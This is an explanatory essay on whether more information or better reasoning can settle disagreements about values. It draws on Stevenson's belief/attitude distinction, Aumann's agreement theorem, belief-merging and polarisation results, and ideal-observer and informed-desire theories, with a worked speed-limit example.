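# Can greater intelligence or information resolve disagreement about values?

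## The difference between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

People who disagree about what to do may expect different things to happen, care about different things, or both. Two town council members who disagree about a new road may want the same things from it and differ only over how much traffic it will carry. Or they may accept the same traffic figures and differ over whether a shorter drive is worth losing a wood. Traffic counts can settle the first disagreement, but it is much less clear how they could help with the second.

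Philosophers have long asked how far knowledge can settle questions of value. The problem now belongs mainly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Economists, psychologists and forecasting researchers have since added evidence. The practical question is whether being more intelligent or better informed gives a person or machine any authority over what others ought to want.

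### Belief and attitude

The usual distinction between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, whose *Facts and Values* (1963) separates disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when two doctors give different causes for an illness. They disagree in attitude when their attitudes, meaning any dispositions to be for or against something, cannot both be satisfied, as when two friends plan to dine together but want different restaurants.

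The subject of an argument does not show whether it is a disagreement in belief or in attitude. Two people who disagree about whether most voters will favour a new tax are arguing about the voters' attitudes, but their disagreement is in belief, and they might vote the same way themselves.

Most moral arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union says that a company ought to pay higher wages and the company disagrees. They differ over facts, such as how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. They also differ in attitude, and in Stevenson's view this difference determines which facts matter and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change what either side wants. If the company accepts the higher wage while still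 disputing the cost of living, the union will drop the point about living costs. If the two sides agree on every fact and still want different wages, neither will consider the matter settled.

Learning facts can still change attitudes a great deal, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child who comes to believe that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. Scientific methods can therefore end a dispute about values, but only to the extent that sharing beliefs would lead people to share attitudes. In a 1937 article, *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, Stevenson asked whether two people who applied those methods exhaustively and without error could completely resolve an ethical dispute, and answered that "sometimes they can, and sometimes they cannot". His example of failure is a dispute over public relief for the poor. One man is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold,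 or one is unemployed and the other rich, and they may go on disagreeing after they have learned every consequence of the policy.

These imagined cases support only a claim about what is possible. In his later essay, Stevenson calls lasting disagreement between fully informed people "logically possible" but doesn't say how likely it is. He treats the opposite assumption, that science can always settle arguments about value, as a maxim that has no evidence behind it but is useful because it keeps people looking for the factual errors behind their disagreements.

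Stevenson's definition has weak spots. Björnsson's *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* describes two people who want to buy the same apartment, neither of whom would object if the seller chose the other. Their wants conflict, but they do not seem to disagree about anything. In another case, one person thinks it morally better to do an act than not to do it, and another thinks the two options morally equal. They plainly disagree, although the second person has nothing against the act. Stevenson also required that neither side be content to leave the other's attitude alone. This fits people who are arguing, but it fits poorly when people hold opposed views and have no wish to argue. A looser definition is enough for asking what information can do. On this definition, people disagree about values when they differ over what to favour, want or approve,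 whether or not anyone tries to change anyone's mind.

### A speed limit

Suppose a county proposes a lower speed limit. Everyone agrees that it would add 3 million hours a year to drivers' travel time. It would save either 10 lives a year or 2, and nobody is sure which. Ann gives the higher figure a probability of 80%, so she expects the limit to save 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 lives a year. Ben gives it 20%, so he expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

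To judge the limit, Ann and Ben need a forecast, but they must also decide how many hours a life is worth. Suppose both value a life at 500,000 hours. Ann expects the limit to save lives worth 4.2 million hours, which is more than the 3 million hours lost, so she supports it. Ben expects it to save lives worth only 1.8 million hours, so he opposes it. The limit breaks even at six lives, which is what they would expect if they gave the higher figure a probability of 50%. If they came to agree on a probability, both would support the limit if it was above 50% and oppose it if it was below. They disagree in attitude towards the limit only because they disagree in belief, so a shared forecast would end the dispute.

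If Ben instead values a life at 250,000 hours, his break-even point moves to twelve lives, which is more than anyone estimates the limit could save.

| Lives expected | Benefit at 500,000 hours a life | Benefit at 250,000 hours a life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 million hours: against | 0.5 million hours: against |
| 3.6 | 1.8 million hours: against | 0.9 million hours: against |
| 8.4 | 4.2 million hours: for | 2.1 million hours: against |
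| 10 | 5.0 million hours: for | 2.5 million hours: against |

Ann could persuade Ben completely about the roads, to the point where he is certain of 10 lives, and he would still vote no.

If *v* is the value of a life in hours and *p* the probability of the higher figure, a person favours the limit when *v* × (2 + 8*p*) is more than 3 million. Whatever the evidence about lives, anyone with a *v* below 300,000 opposes the limit and anyone with a *v* above 1.5 million supports it. The evidence can change the verdict only for people between those figures. People can also differ widely in values and never find out from this vote. For example, someone who values a life at 50,000 hours and someone who values it at 250,000 will both oppose the limit every time.

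Such rates can be estimated from real choices. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that 21 American states that raised their speed limits saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. They treat the figure as an upper bound on how much the adopting states valued a life, since a state that valued it more would have kept the old limit. Ann and Ben both value a life at well above this figure. But inferring a state's values from its choice depends on what its legislators believed. If they expected few extra deaths, they could have valued a life much more highly and still raised the limit.

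### How information can create a disagreement

If Ann still values a life at 500,000 hours and Ben at 250,000, and both at first believe that the limit would save 2 lives, both oppose it. Then a good study shows that it would save 10, and both accept the study. Ann now supports the limit, because 10 lives are worth 5 million hours to her. Ben still opposes it, because they are worth only 2.5 million to him, so correcting their shared factual error has made them disagree.

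Their values differed all along, but the difference had no effect while they shared a mistaken belief about the road. Neither of them misread the study, through bias or by accident. So agreement on a policy is poor evidence that people share values, and a disagreement that appears when they learn new facts is poor evidence that someone has misread those facts.

A dispute about what to do can also be entirely about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement contrasts a student couple's dispute over whether top grades are harder to get in economics or in philosophy with their dispute over whether to move in together. The second dispute is about what to do, but the couple might still disagree only about how well they would get on. Ann and Ben likewise disagreed only about facts when they both valued a life at 500,000 hours.

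### Where the facts run out

Further argument may still change Ben's figure of 250,000 hours. Philosophers say that a thing has instrumental value when people want it for what it leads to, and final value when they want it for its own sake. Speed limits have only instrumental value. Time on the road is also mostly instrumental, because it matters for what people would do with the hours. Ben's figure may therefore depend partly on forecasts. Perhaps he thinks that most of the people the limit would save are very old and have few years left. If the records show that most are under thirty, he may double his figure and join Ann.

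A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even when both people shared all non-moral facts and made no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the word "radical" for nearly the same thing, a moral disagreement that would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Many familiar disputes may not be fundamental. People often take opposite sides on the death penalty because they expect it to have different effects. Two societies with the same basic principles may reach opposite verdicts on polygamy if their conditions differ enough. Björnsson's example, what a country owes to refugees and to its own poor, involves both kinds of disagreement. People disagree partly about how help affects those who give and receive it, but some of the dispute would survive agreement on the effects because they have different ideas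 of what they owe to others.

Sorting real disputes in this way is hard, because nobody has all the facts and people don't agree on a full list of errors. For example, some philosophers think strong emotion distorts judgement, while others think emotion can help a person see what matters. Until such questions are settled, confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is radical may be premature, according to the encyclopedia's entry. Philosophers have tried to avoid the difficulty by asking what an imaginary, fully informed "ideal observer" would want, but people disagree about that too.

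Ben may disagree with Ann for several reasons. He may lack information because he has not seen the crash records. He may have the records but reason badly. For example, he may multiply 20% by 10 lives, get 2, and forget the 2 lives that the limit saves even if the lower figure is right. Or he may have a different goal. Crash records will give him the missing information, and an arithmetic lesson will correct his mistake. A person who excels at prediction is good at getting information and reasoning from it, but could still value a life at ten hours.

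Reasoning can help with disagreements about values by exposing inconsistencies. Suppose that Ben once voted for railway barriers that took 500,000 hours of people's time for each life they saved. He now rejects a speed limit that would take 300,000 hours per life if it saved 10 lives. Unless he can point to a relevant difference between the cases, he has to revise one of these judgments to be consistent. He could accept the speed limit or decide that he was wrong to support the barriers, and logic alone doesn't determine which he should do.

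Disputes about facts can also be hard to resolve. Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, discusses a creationist who believes on the authority of the Bible that the Earth is 6,000 years old and a scientist who believes on geological evidence that it is several billion. They disagree about a fact, but argument usually cannot settle it because each trusts a source that the other rejects. They can make progress if the creationist accepts even one geological method that could override scripture. More evidence helps when people already agree, at least in part, on what counts as evidence.

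### Realists, expressivists and relativists

Suppose Ann says that keeping the old limit is wrong, and Ben says it is not. Philosophers disagree about what kind of conflict this is.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On their view, Ann and Ben have incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth, and at most one is right. Expressivists, whose view developed from theories like Stevenson's, hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan to act, and does not describe a moral fact. They see Ann and Ben's disagreement as a conflict of attitudes.

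Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group, so Ann and Ben may both be saying something true. Relativists then have to explain why Ann and Ben disagree. On the crudest version, Ann reports that she disapproves of the old limit and Ben reports that he does not, and both reports can be true. Some relativists answer, as expressivists do, that the disagreement is a clash of attitudes. Others say that Ann affirms and Ben denies the same claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it, so no one assessing it can consider both of them right.

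The choice between these theories changes what a fundamental disagreement is. For a realist, it is itself a disagreement in belief, about a moral fact, which is why the definition refers to sharing all *non-moral* facts. The choice matters less for everyday disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement notes that all sides can accept that moral disputes typically come with clashing desires and often grow out of different non-moral beliefs. A realist and an expressivist can agree on the speed-limit arithmetic while disagreeing about whether there is a correct number of hours.

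### What it means to resolve a disagreement

Resolving a disagreement can simply mean coming to agree. Melchior uses the word this way, for people who start with different attitudes to a claim and reach the same one through argument, in a broad sense that includes demonstrations and looking things up. People can agree in this way without settling the question. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Richard Feldman's remark that two people who both suspend judgement have overcome their disagreement without resolving the issue. If Ann and Ben both valued a life at 500,000 hours, they could agree by each moving to a probability of 50%, without learning anything more about the road. They would then expect six lives and find the costs and benefits exactly equal.

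Feldman (2005) was replying to Robert Fogelin, who had argued that some deep disagreements cannot be rationally resolved. Henderson objects that the reply largely misses Fogelin's worry that the parties lack the common ground that argument needs, since two people can both suspend judgement without gaining common ground.

Resolving a disagreement can also mean finding the correct answer, which one person may do while everyone else stays wrong. The question about the number of lives has a correct answer, and several years of crash records under the new limit would help greatly in finding it. A realist can say that the question about the exchange rate has one too, even if nobody ever learns it. A relativist can say it has one only relative to some standard, and an expressivist must first explain what finding a correct answer would mean.

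The parties may instead reach a decision that all of them accept. Stevenson's union and company might send their wage dispute to arbitration because each would prefer even a ruling against it to continued deadlock. They would then agree in attitude about the procedure while still disagreeing about pay. Ann and Ben could likewise accept a vote, or a compromise that lowers the limit only on the most dangerous stretches, without either of them changing their forecast or exchange rate.

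## Theorems about when shared information produces agreement

Several theorems describe how people can come to share a belief by sharing information. This is a better kind of agreement than Ann and Ben would reach about the road by each moving halfway, since they would learn nothing by doing that. The theorems are about ideal reasoners who revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The probability before the evidence is called the prior, and the probability after it is called the posterior.

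### Learning from someone else's estimate

Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a bridge is unsafe. Each privately runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the tests err independently. Ann's test indicates that the bridge is unsafe, and Ben's indicates that it is safe. Ann's result is four times as likely if the bridge is unsafe (80% against 20%), so her odds that it is unsafe go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Ben's go to 1:4, or 20%.

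They now tell each other these percentages and nothing else. Ann knows Ben's starting probability and how accurate his test is, so she can infer that his result was "safe". She multiplies her odds of 4:1 by the 1:4 from his result and gets 1:1. Ben does the equivalent calculation, and both are back at 50%.

They meet in the middle only because their tests are equally good. If Ann's test were right 90% of the time, the combined odds would be 9:1 times 1:4, or 9:4, and both would settle at about 69% rather than 55%, the midpoint of their estimates. If both of the original tests had found the bridge unsafe, Ann and Ben would have started out agreeing on 80% and ended at 94%.

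### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them even if they share none of their evidence.

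The proof starts with Ann's information, which sorts the possible states of the world into groups. She knows which group the actual state is in, but she can't tell the states within it apart. Ben's information sorts the same states differently. If their posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states *S*, containing the actual one, that is made up of whole groups of Ann's and also of whole groups of Ben's. Ann would give the claim the same probability, *q*₁, in each of her groups in *S*. The claim's probability given *S* is a weighted average of those probabilities, so it is also *q*₁. The same argument with Ben's groups gives *q*₂. Ann and Ben have the same prior, so the claim has only one probability given *S*, and *q*₁ = *q*₂.

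Two people can know each other's probability for a claim and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which could be the faces of a four-sided die. Suppose the die lands on 1, and the claim is that it landed on 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the result is in the lower half (1–2) or the upper half (3–4), so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Ben learns only whether the die landed on 4. It didn't, so he gives the claim 1/3. Ann knows the die didn't land on 4, so she can work out Ben's probability. Ben can work out hers because it would be 1/2 whatever the die showed. But Ben thinks the die may have landed on 3, and in that case Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

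If Ann and Ben take turns stating their figures, the difference disappears. Ann says 1/2, as Ben expected. Ben says 1/3, so Ann can rule out a 4. If the die had landed on 3, Ann would now know it and her figure would drop to zero. She says 1/2 again, so Ben rules out a 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Such exchanges always end in agreement after a finite number of steps if the number of possible states is finite. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis first proved this in 1982 and restate it in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). Each announcement either rules out some states or leaves the list as it was, and a finite list can shrink only so many times. Before they agree, one person may repeat an estimate of 3/4 and the other 1/4 for any finite number of rounds. Any finite series of estimates could be the start of a rational dialogue, provided that whenever one person claims certainty the other agrees at once.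 Two people who keep repeating their estimates are therefore not necessarily irrational, and the same is true of forecasters who debated without agreeing.

Two people can come close to agreement without a long exchange, even when both know a great deal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that about 1/(*pε*²) messages are enough to bring their estimates within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *p*, as Bosworth and Taylor (2020) report in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*. For example, about 1,000 messages are enough to bring them within ten percentage points at least nine times out of ten, however complicated the subject.

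People who agree in this way may still be badly informed. The LessWrong post *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 paper, gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and estimate the probability that their results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing by repeating their estimates. If they told each other their numbers, they would know whether the rolls matched.

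### Different starting points

Aumann's theorem depends heavily on the common prior. Suppose Ann gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and Ben gives it 20%, and both see the same evidence, which is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann moves to 80% and Ben to 50%. Each knows exactly why the other differs, so neither can infer anything further, and they stay 30 points apart.

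The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann says his own theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He doesn't think this evidence is conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

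In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied what happens when two people with different priors watch the same stream of evidence indefinitely. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on their theorem, illustrates it with two people watching the same coin. One starts out giving heads an 11% chance on the next toss and the other 89%. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss are 63.5% and 64.7% after 600 tosses.

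Blackwell and Dubins proved that the gap between the two people's probabilities shrinks toward zero for every future event, not just the next toss. These events include "more than 6,500 of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads". Agreement on all of them takes much longer than agreement on the next toss. In the simulation, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event was still 23 percentage points after 600 tosses. Reducing it to one point would take about 340,000 tosses, by QuantEcon's approximation.

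The theorem requires that neither person rule out an event that the other thinks possible. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ben is certain that it lands heads 40% of the time. Both regard every finite sequence of heads and tails as possible. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other is certain of, so no number of tosses will change either person's mind.

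This condition is stricter than it may seem. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that two people can meet it when one gives an event 99% and the other 1%, but fail it when one gives an event zero and the other one in a million. They argue that rationality does not require it. People cannot always ensure that they meet it by giving every possibility a probability above zero, because when there are enough possibilities, as with a quantity that can take any value on a continuous scale, every prior has to give zero to some of them. Even when people meet the condition, the theorem shows only that each is certain that their opinions will merge. Their opinions may not merge if something happens to which they gave zero probability. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that, under a weaker condition, the guarantee is only that each person is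 certain the two will either reach consensus or polarise.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister took a bribe. Ann and Ben both thought this was 50% likely before they read the story. Ann thinks the paper is four times as likely to print the story if it is true than if it is false, so she moves to 80%. Ben thinks the paper prints smears and tends to bury real scandals, so he thinks it is four times as likely to print the story if it is false, and he moves to 20%.

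Ann and Ben have the same numbers as after the bridge tests, but now sharing those numbers doesn't help them agree. After the bridge tests, each had evidence the other lacked, and the two pieces cancelled out. Here both have read the same story, so when Ben says 20%, Ann learns only how he reads the paper, or nothing if she already knew that.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is 4 for Ann and 1/4 for Ben. Nielsen and Stewart show that if two people initially give the claim the same probability, evidence moves them in opposite directions exactly when one person's ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1. If they start with different probabilities, evidence moves each away from the other exactly when the person who started higher has a ratio above 1 and the person who started lower has a ratio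 below 1.

People can polarise without disagreeing about anyone's honesty. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person gives an event *G* a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with *G*. Both people give 50% to the claim that the coin and *G* will "match", meaning that either the coin lands heads and *G* occurs, or it lands tails and *G* does not. When they learn that the coin landed heads, the claim becomes equivalent to *G*, so the first person's probability for it falls from 50% to 10% and the second's rises from 50% to 90%.

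Psychologists have sometimes treated polarisation as simply a failure of reasoning. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed studies, and each side hardened its views. Two researchers later wrote that no conceivable normative strategy would produce such behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that general claim, but they don't show that the participants reasoned well. That would depend on whether the participants had good grounds for interpreting the studies as they did.

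Ann and Ben's dispute about the newspaper is still a disagreement in belief. If they checked a hundred of the paper's old stories, they would probably agree more about how far to trust it, and then about the bribe.

### Small doubts about how to read evidence

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people who almost agree about how to read the evidence can still disagree substantially about the conclusion, even with unlimited evidence.

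Suppose Ann and Ben read an endless series of reports, each for or against some claim. Ann expects almost exactly 70% of the reports to be favourable if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Ben expects almost exactly 71% and 29%. If both were completely sure of these figures, any lasting majority of favourable reports would make both certain that the claim is true. But each also allows a tiny probability that the reports are uninformative, in which case any proportion of them might be favourable, whether or not the claim is true.

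Then exactly 70% of the reports are favourable. Ann becomes almost certain that the claim is true. Ben had expected 71%, and a shortfall over an endless series can't be bad luck, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative and goes back to his prior. If Ann's prior was 1/3 and Ben's 2/3, their final beliefs will differ by at least 1/3, whatever proportion of the reports is favourable. This holds however small their doubts are and however close the two expected figures are. Before the reports begin, each is nearly certain that he or she will learn the truth and that the other will not.

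The authors give an example in which a reaction like Ben's seems sensible, though it may look perverse. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with three papers in it looks strong, and one with five looks stronger. If a candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

Small doubts don't always have this effect. In a standard class of cases, agreement survives if the probability of a surprising frequency falls exponentially with its distance from the expected one, as in a normal distribution. It fails if the probability falls more slowly, as a power of the distance. Even when agreement eventually fails, people's beliefs may stay close for a long time first.

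Ann and Ben now both forecast that 70% of future reports will be favourable, so no record of these forecasts could distinguish between them. They still disagree about the underlying claim, which is usually what people want to know about. Acemoglu and colleagues draw a comparison with economists judging a policy, who care about what it will do, not how often future studies will report an effect.

### Why the theorems leave utilities alone

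Good decisions depend on probabilities and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be. In the speed-limit example, the utilities were the number of hours that Ann and Ben each thought a life was worth, so the two could share a forecast and still disagree about the limit.

Aumann's proof uses a set of possible states, a prior and two people's information. It holds whatever utilities Ann and Ben have, and so does the merging theorem. A rule for combining utilities, such as averaging them, needs a separate justification.

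People can learn about each other's utilities. If Ben says that he would rather risk the bridge collapsing than close it for a month, Ann should become more confident that he does prefer this. With a common prior, they can't knowingly disagree about this fact about Ben. But Ann has no reason yet to share his preference. She changed her estimate when she heard Ben's 20% because the state of the bridge had affected his test. His preferences would be evidence for her in the same way only if some fact about what is worth wanting had helped to shape them.

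### Applying Aumann to moral claims

Moral realists believe there are such facts. If "pain is bad" is true or false, people can give it a probability, and Aumann's theorem should apply to it as it does to the bridge. Bosworth and Taylor use this idea against political liberalism, the theory of John Rawls and others that reasonable citizens can agree on fair rules for living together while agreeing to disagree about what makes a life good. They argue that if ideally rational citizens could agree on the rules, most of the conditions that made this possible would also make them agree about the good life.

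The theorem would require a common moral prior, meaning a single set of starting probabilities for claims such as "pain is bad" and "faith is good", and for what people would feel or conclude if each claim were true or false. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on whether it is wrong to break a promise when nobody is harmed, and both treat a person's considered intuition as a test that is right 80% of the time. Ann's intuition is that it is wrong and Ben's is that it isn't. If their errors are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for the bridge, and both return to 50%.

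The 80% figure is hard to justify for moral intuitions, because nobody has a set of moral questions with undisputed answers on which to score them. Engineers, by contrast, can check a test on bridges that later stood or fell. Ann may trust her own intuitions more than Ben's, while Ben trusts his own more than hers. They then have different priors, so the theorem no longer applies.

Bosworth and Taylor reply with the economist Robin Hanson's argument that rational people can have different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. If someone learns that an experimenter altered their brain to make them believe that fleas sing, they should stop believing it. Likewise, people who got their moral outlook by copying the adults around them have no reason to think that they happened to copy the right ones. Bosworth and Taylor suggest that people should examine how their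 moral views arose and give more weight to those formed in conditions favourable to finding the truth, such as a culture of free discussion.

Hanson's argument gives people a reason to be less sure of the outlook they grew up with, but it doesn't supply a common outlook to replace it. Someone who regards revelation as the best guide to the good will trust a devout community over one that debates freely. To show that free discussion leads to moral truth, one would need moral truths to check its conclusions against, and the parties disagree about what those are.

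Expressivists, who hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, can refuse to apply the theorem to moral judgements. Bosworth and Taylor answer that people still take their own moral views to be true, and that this is enough because the theorem concerns what people believe and doesn't guarantee that they are right. But the theorem requires an event, which is a set of possible states that is the same for both people. If calling "pain is bad" true is only another way of expressing an attitude, it is unclear what that set would be.

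Bosworth and Taylor see one good way to escape the theorem, which is to treat basic claims about the good as indexical. An indexical expression, such as "I" or "here", depends on who uses it and where. If Ann says "I live in the United Kingdom", Ben should become more confident that she lives there, but it would be absurd for him to become more confident that he does. If "pain is bad" similarly depends on the speaker's standpoint, Ann and Ben are assessing different claims when they consider that sentence. They can fully agree about what is bad from each standpoint and still give the sentence different probabilities.

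Bosworth and Taylor argue for this reading by analogy. Asked why recessions are bad, a person may say that they cause unemployment, which makes people dissatisfied with their lives, and finally that being satisfied with one's life just is good. Similarly, people asked how they know that they are the person now speaking end up saying that they just know. A realist can answer that every chain of reasons stops somewhere, even in logic and arithmetic, and that this doesn't make arithmetic depend on the speaker. Bosworth and Taylor concede that few people think their own basic values are indexical. A Christian will usually think that a Muslim who believes faith in Allah is good is mistaken.

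Even on the indexical reading, the theorem covers many disagreements. Whether unemployment causes pain is a question of fact, so people with common priors can't agree to disagree about it, or about whether unemployment is bad if pain is bad. But settling such questions may not bring people's values any closer. Bosworth and Taylor imagine a reader of John Stuart Mill who values autonomy because it makes people happy, then learns that it sometimes doesn't. The reader could stop valuing autonomy in those cases or decide that it was worth having for its own sake all along, and on the indexical view neither response is a mistake.

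## Arguments about whether fully informed and rational people would share values

Many philosophers doubt that values are as independent of facts and reasoning as the example of Mill's reader suggests. They idealise, meaning they imagine people with full information, perfect reasoning or much more time to reflect, and ask what those people would value. If they would all value the same things, no disagreement about values is fundamental. Ann and Ben would then differ over how many hours a life is worth only because at least one of them has missed something.

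Whether fully informed and rational people would share values depends largely on what "rational" means. If being rational includes valuing the right things, rational people agree by definition, and the claim that they would agree is trivial. If it requires only consistency, people with monstrous aims can be rational too. Philosophers who expect people to converge have looked for a standard of rationality that doesn't assume which values are right but is still demanding enough to produce agreement.

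### Ideal observers and informed desires

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act wrong means saying that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes this observer as factually omniscient, maximally imaginative, consistent, dispassionate and impartial. In the speed-limit dispute, such an observer would know who would die and who would be late for work, and could imagine both vividly.

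But it isn't clear why two ideal observers would have to react alike. Impartiality rules out favouring friends, but it allows both Ann's figure of 500,000 hours a life and Ben's of 250,000, since each applies the same figure to everyone. Firth's followers could add a trait, such as a particular degree of benevolence, but then people who disagree about values will disagree about whether the observer should have it.

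Smyth instead objects that nobody can know what an ideal observer would believe. If right acts are those with the best consequences, the observer must know every consequence of an act until the heat death of the universe. He also thinks that the variety of actual moral views is no evidence about whether ideal observers would differ. Philosophers can reply by lowering the standard for an ideal observer. Smyth suspects that those who write about "fully rational" people usually mean people thinking in reasonably favourable conditions. Such people are easier to learn about, but they can still make mistakes, so a disagreement between them might not be fundamental.

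In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, counted a person's desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For example, a man who has feared all dogs since one bit him might lose the fear if he often and vividly thought about how few dogs bite. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, places Brandt in a long line of philosophers who hold that what is good for people is what they would want if they were fully informed. Sobel's examples include a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, and a person who has no wish to try pineapple but would love it.

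One objection is that nobody could have all the relevant information at once. Some of that information is knowledge of what an experience is like, and having one experience can rule out another. For example, someone who has compared many possible first kisses can no longer know what each would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Sobel raised this problem in 1994 but still thinks informed desire is the most plausible account of well-being available. He does not claim to have answered every objection to it.

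### Why idealise at all?

Brandt and others like him are often subjectivists about well-being, meaning they think things are good for people because people want them. David Enoch, a moral realist, asked in a 2005 paper why a subjectivist should care about idealised desires. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares idealising desires to repairing a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no point in repairing it. Likewise, Enoch argues, improving people's desires makes sense if the improved desires are a better guide to what is good for them, but subjectivists deny that what is good for people is independent of their desires.

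Sobel answers that the idealisation is meant to correct people's picture of their options. He compares it to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between samples, vary the order and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. These steps help the taster know what each flavour is like, and the testers need no opinion about which one the taster ought to prefer. Sobel thinks a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not fully a desire for that thing.

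Enoch also argues that subjectivists have a special reason to stick with actual desires. They want a person's good to be something that engages that person, and the wishes of an imaginary, better-informed self may seem alien. Sobel replies that people ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse to ask because the advice might give them new desires. Enoch allows that subjectivists can justify idealising if they present their theory as a revision of how people ordinarily think about value.

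Sobel's answer gives subjectivists a good reason to idealise, but no reason to expect convergence. Two watches in good repair should agree because both track the time, whereas two people who know exactly what chocolate and vanilla taste like may still prefer different flavours. Whether fully informed people would agree about values therefore depends partly on whether their desires track something in common, as watches do, or are more like tastes.

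### Michael Smith's fully rational agents

The philosopher Michael Smith argued for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He claimed that normative reasons, considerations that really count in favour of an action, exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He also claimed that we can have some confidence that they would.

Smith's fully rational agents have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, reason correctly about means and ends, and use their imaginations well. They are not depressed or apathetic, and they try to make their desires coherent and justified. None of these conditions requires a particular aim, so Smith's claims are not true by definition. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith justifies neither claim.

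Smith uses "convergence" to mean that people's desires have the same content from the first-person point of view, even if they want conflicting outcomes. Ann and Ben converge in this sense if each wants the larger slice of cake for himself or herself. If both wanted Ann to have the larger slice, they would want the same outcome, which is a different kind of convergence.

Tastes seem to be an obstacle, since full information will not make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith answers that a person's preferences are part of their circumstances, so rational agents could all agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar. Sobel thinks this may work for tastes, but not everything people care about is a taste. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty,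 and because this is an ideal of his, he doesn't want to be cruel even in a case where he would enjoy it.

Smith's convergence requires rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and to share their ideals, including personal ones. For example, someone may want to always dress well, even if they later stop caring about it, without thinking that others are irrational or immoral to dress badly. Sobel points out that Smith therefore needs much more than agreement about morality.

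Smith gives two arguments for his first claim. The first is that without convergence, people who argue about reasons would be talking about different things, because each would mean "a reason for me". Sobel replies that two people can argue about whether a third has a reason to do something. If reasons depend on what that third person would want after deliberating well, the two are arguing about the same fact, much as they might argue about how red wine affects the body.

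Smith also argues that without convergence, people's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which would be too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel answers that a liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense but is still a good reason to choose chocolate. He adds that if Smith were right and rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have any reason even to avoid pain. Smith could avoid this result by applying his test to one desire at a time, so that disagreement about fashion would not affect reasons to avoid pain. Sobel would still reject this weaker claim, because he thinks people's likings can give them reasons whether or not other rational agents would agree.

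Smith's second claim rests mainly on history. He says that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have settled some disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. He thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Sobel objects that much past agreement had other causes. Some arguments that won people over contained errors of fact or logic. Others succeeded because the listeners were in no position to object, or because of who was speaking. Many were between people who shared a moral education and used words such as "cruel" and "brave" in the same way, so they already agreed about a great deal.

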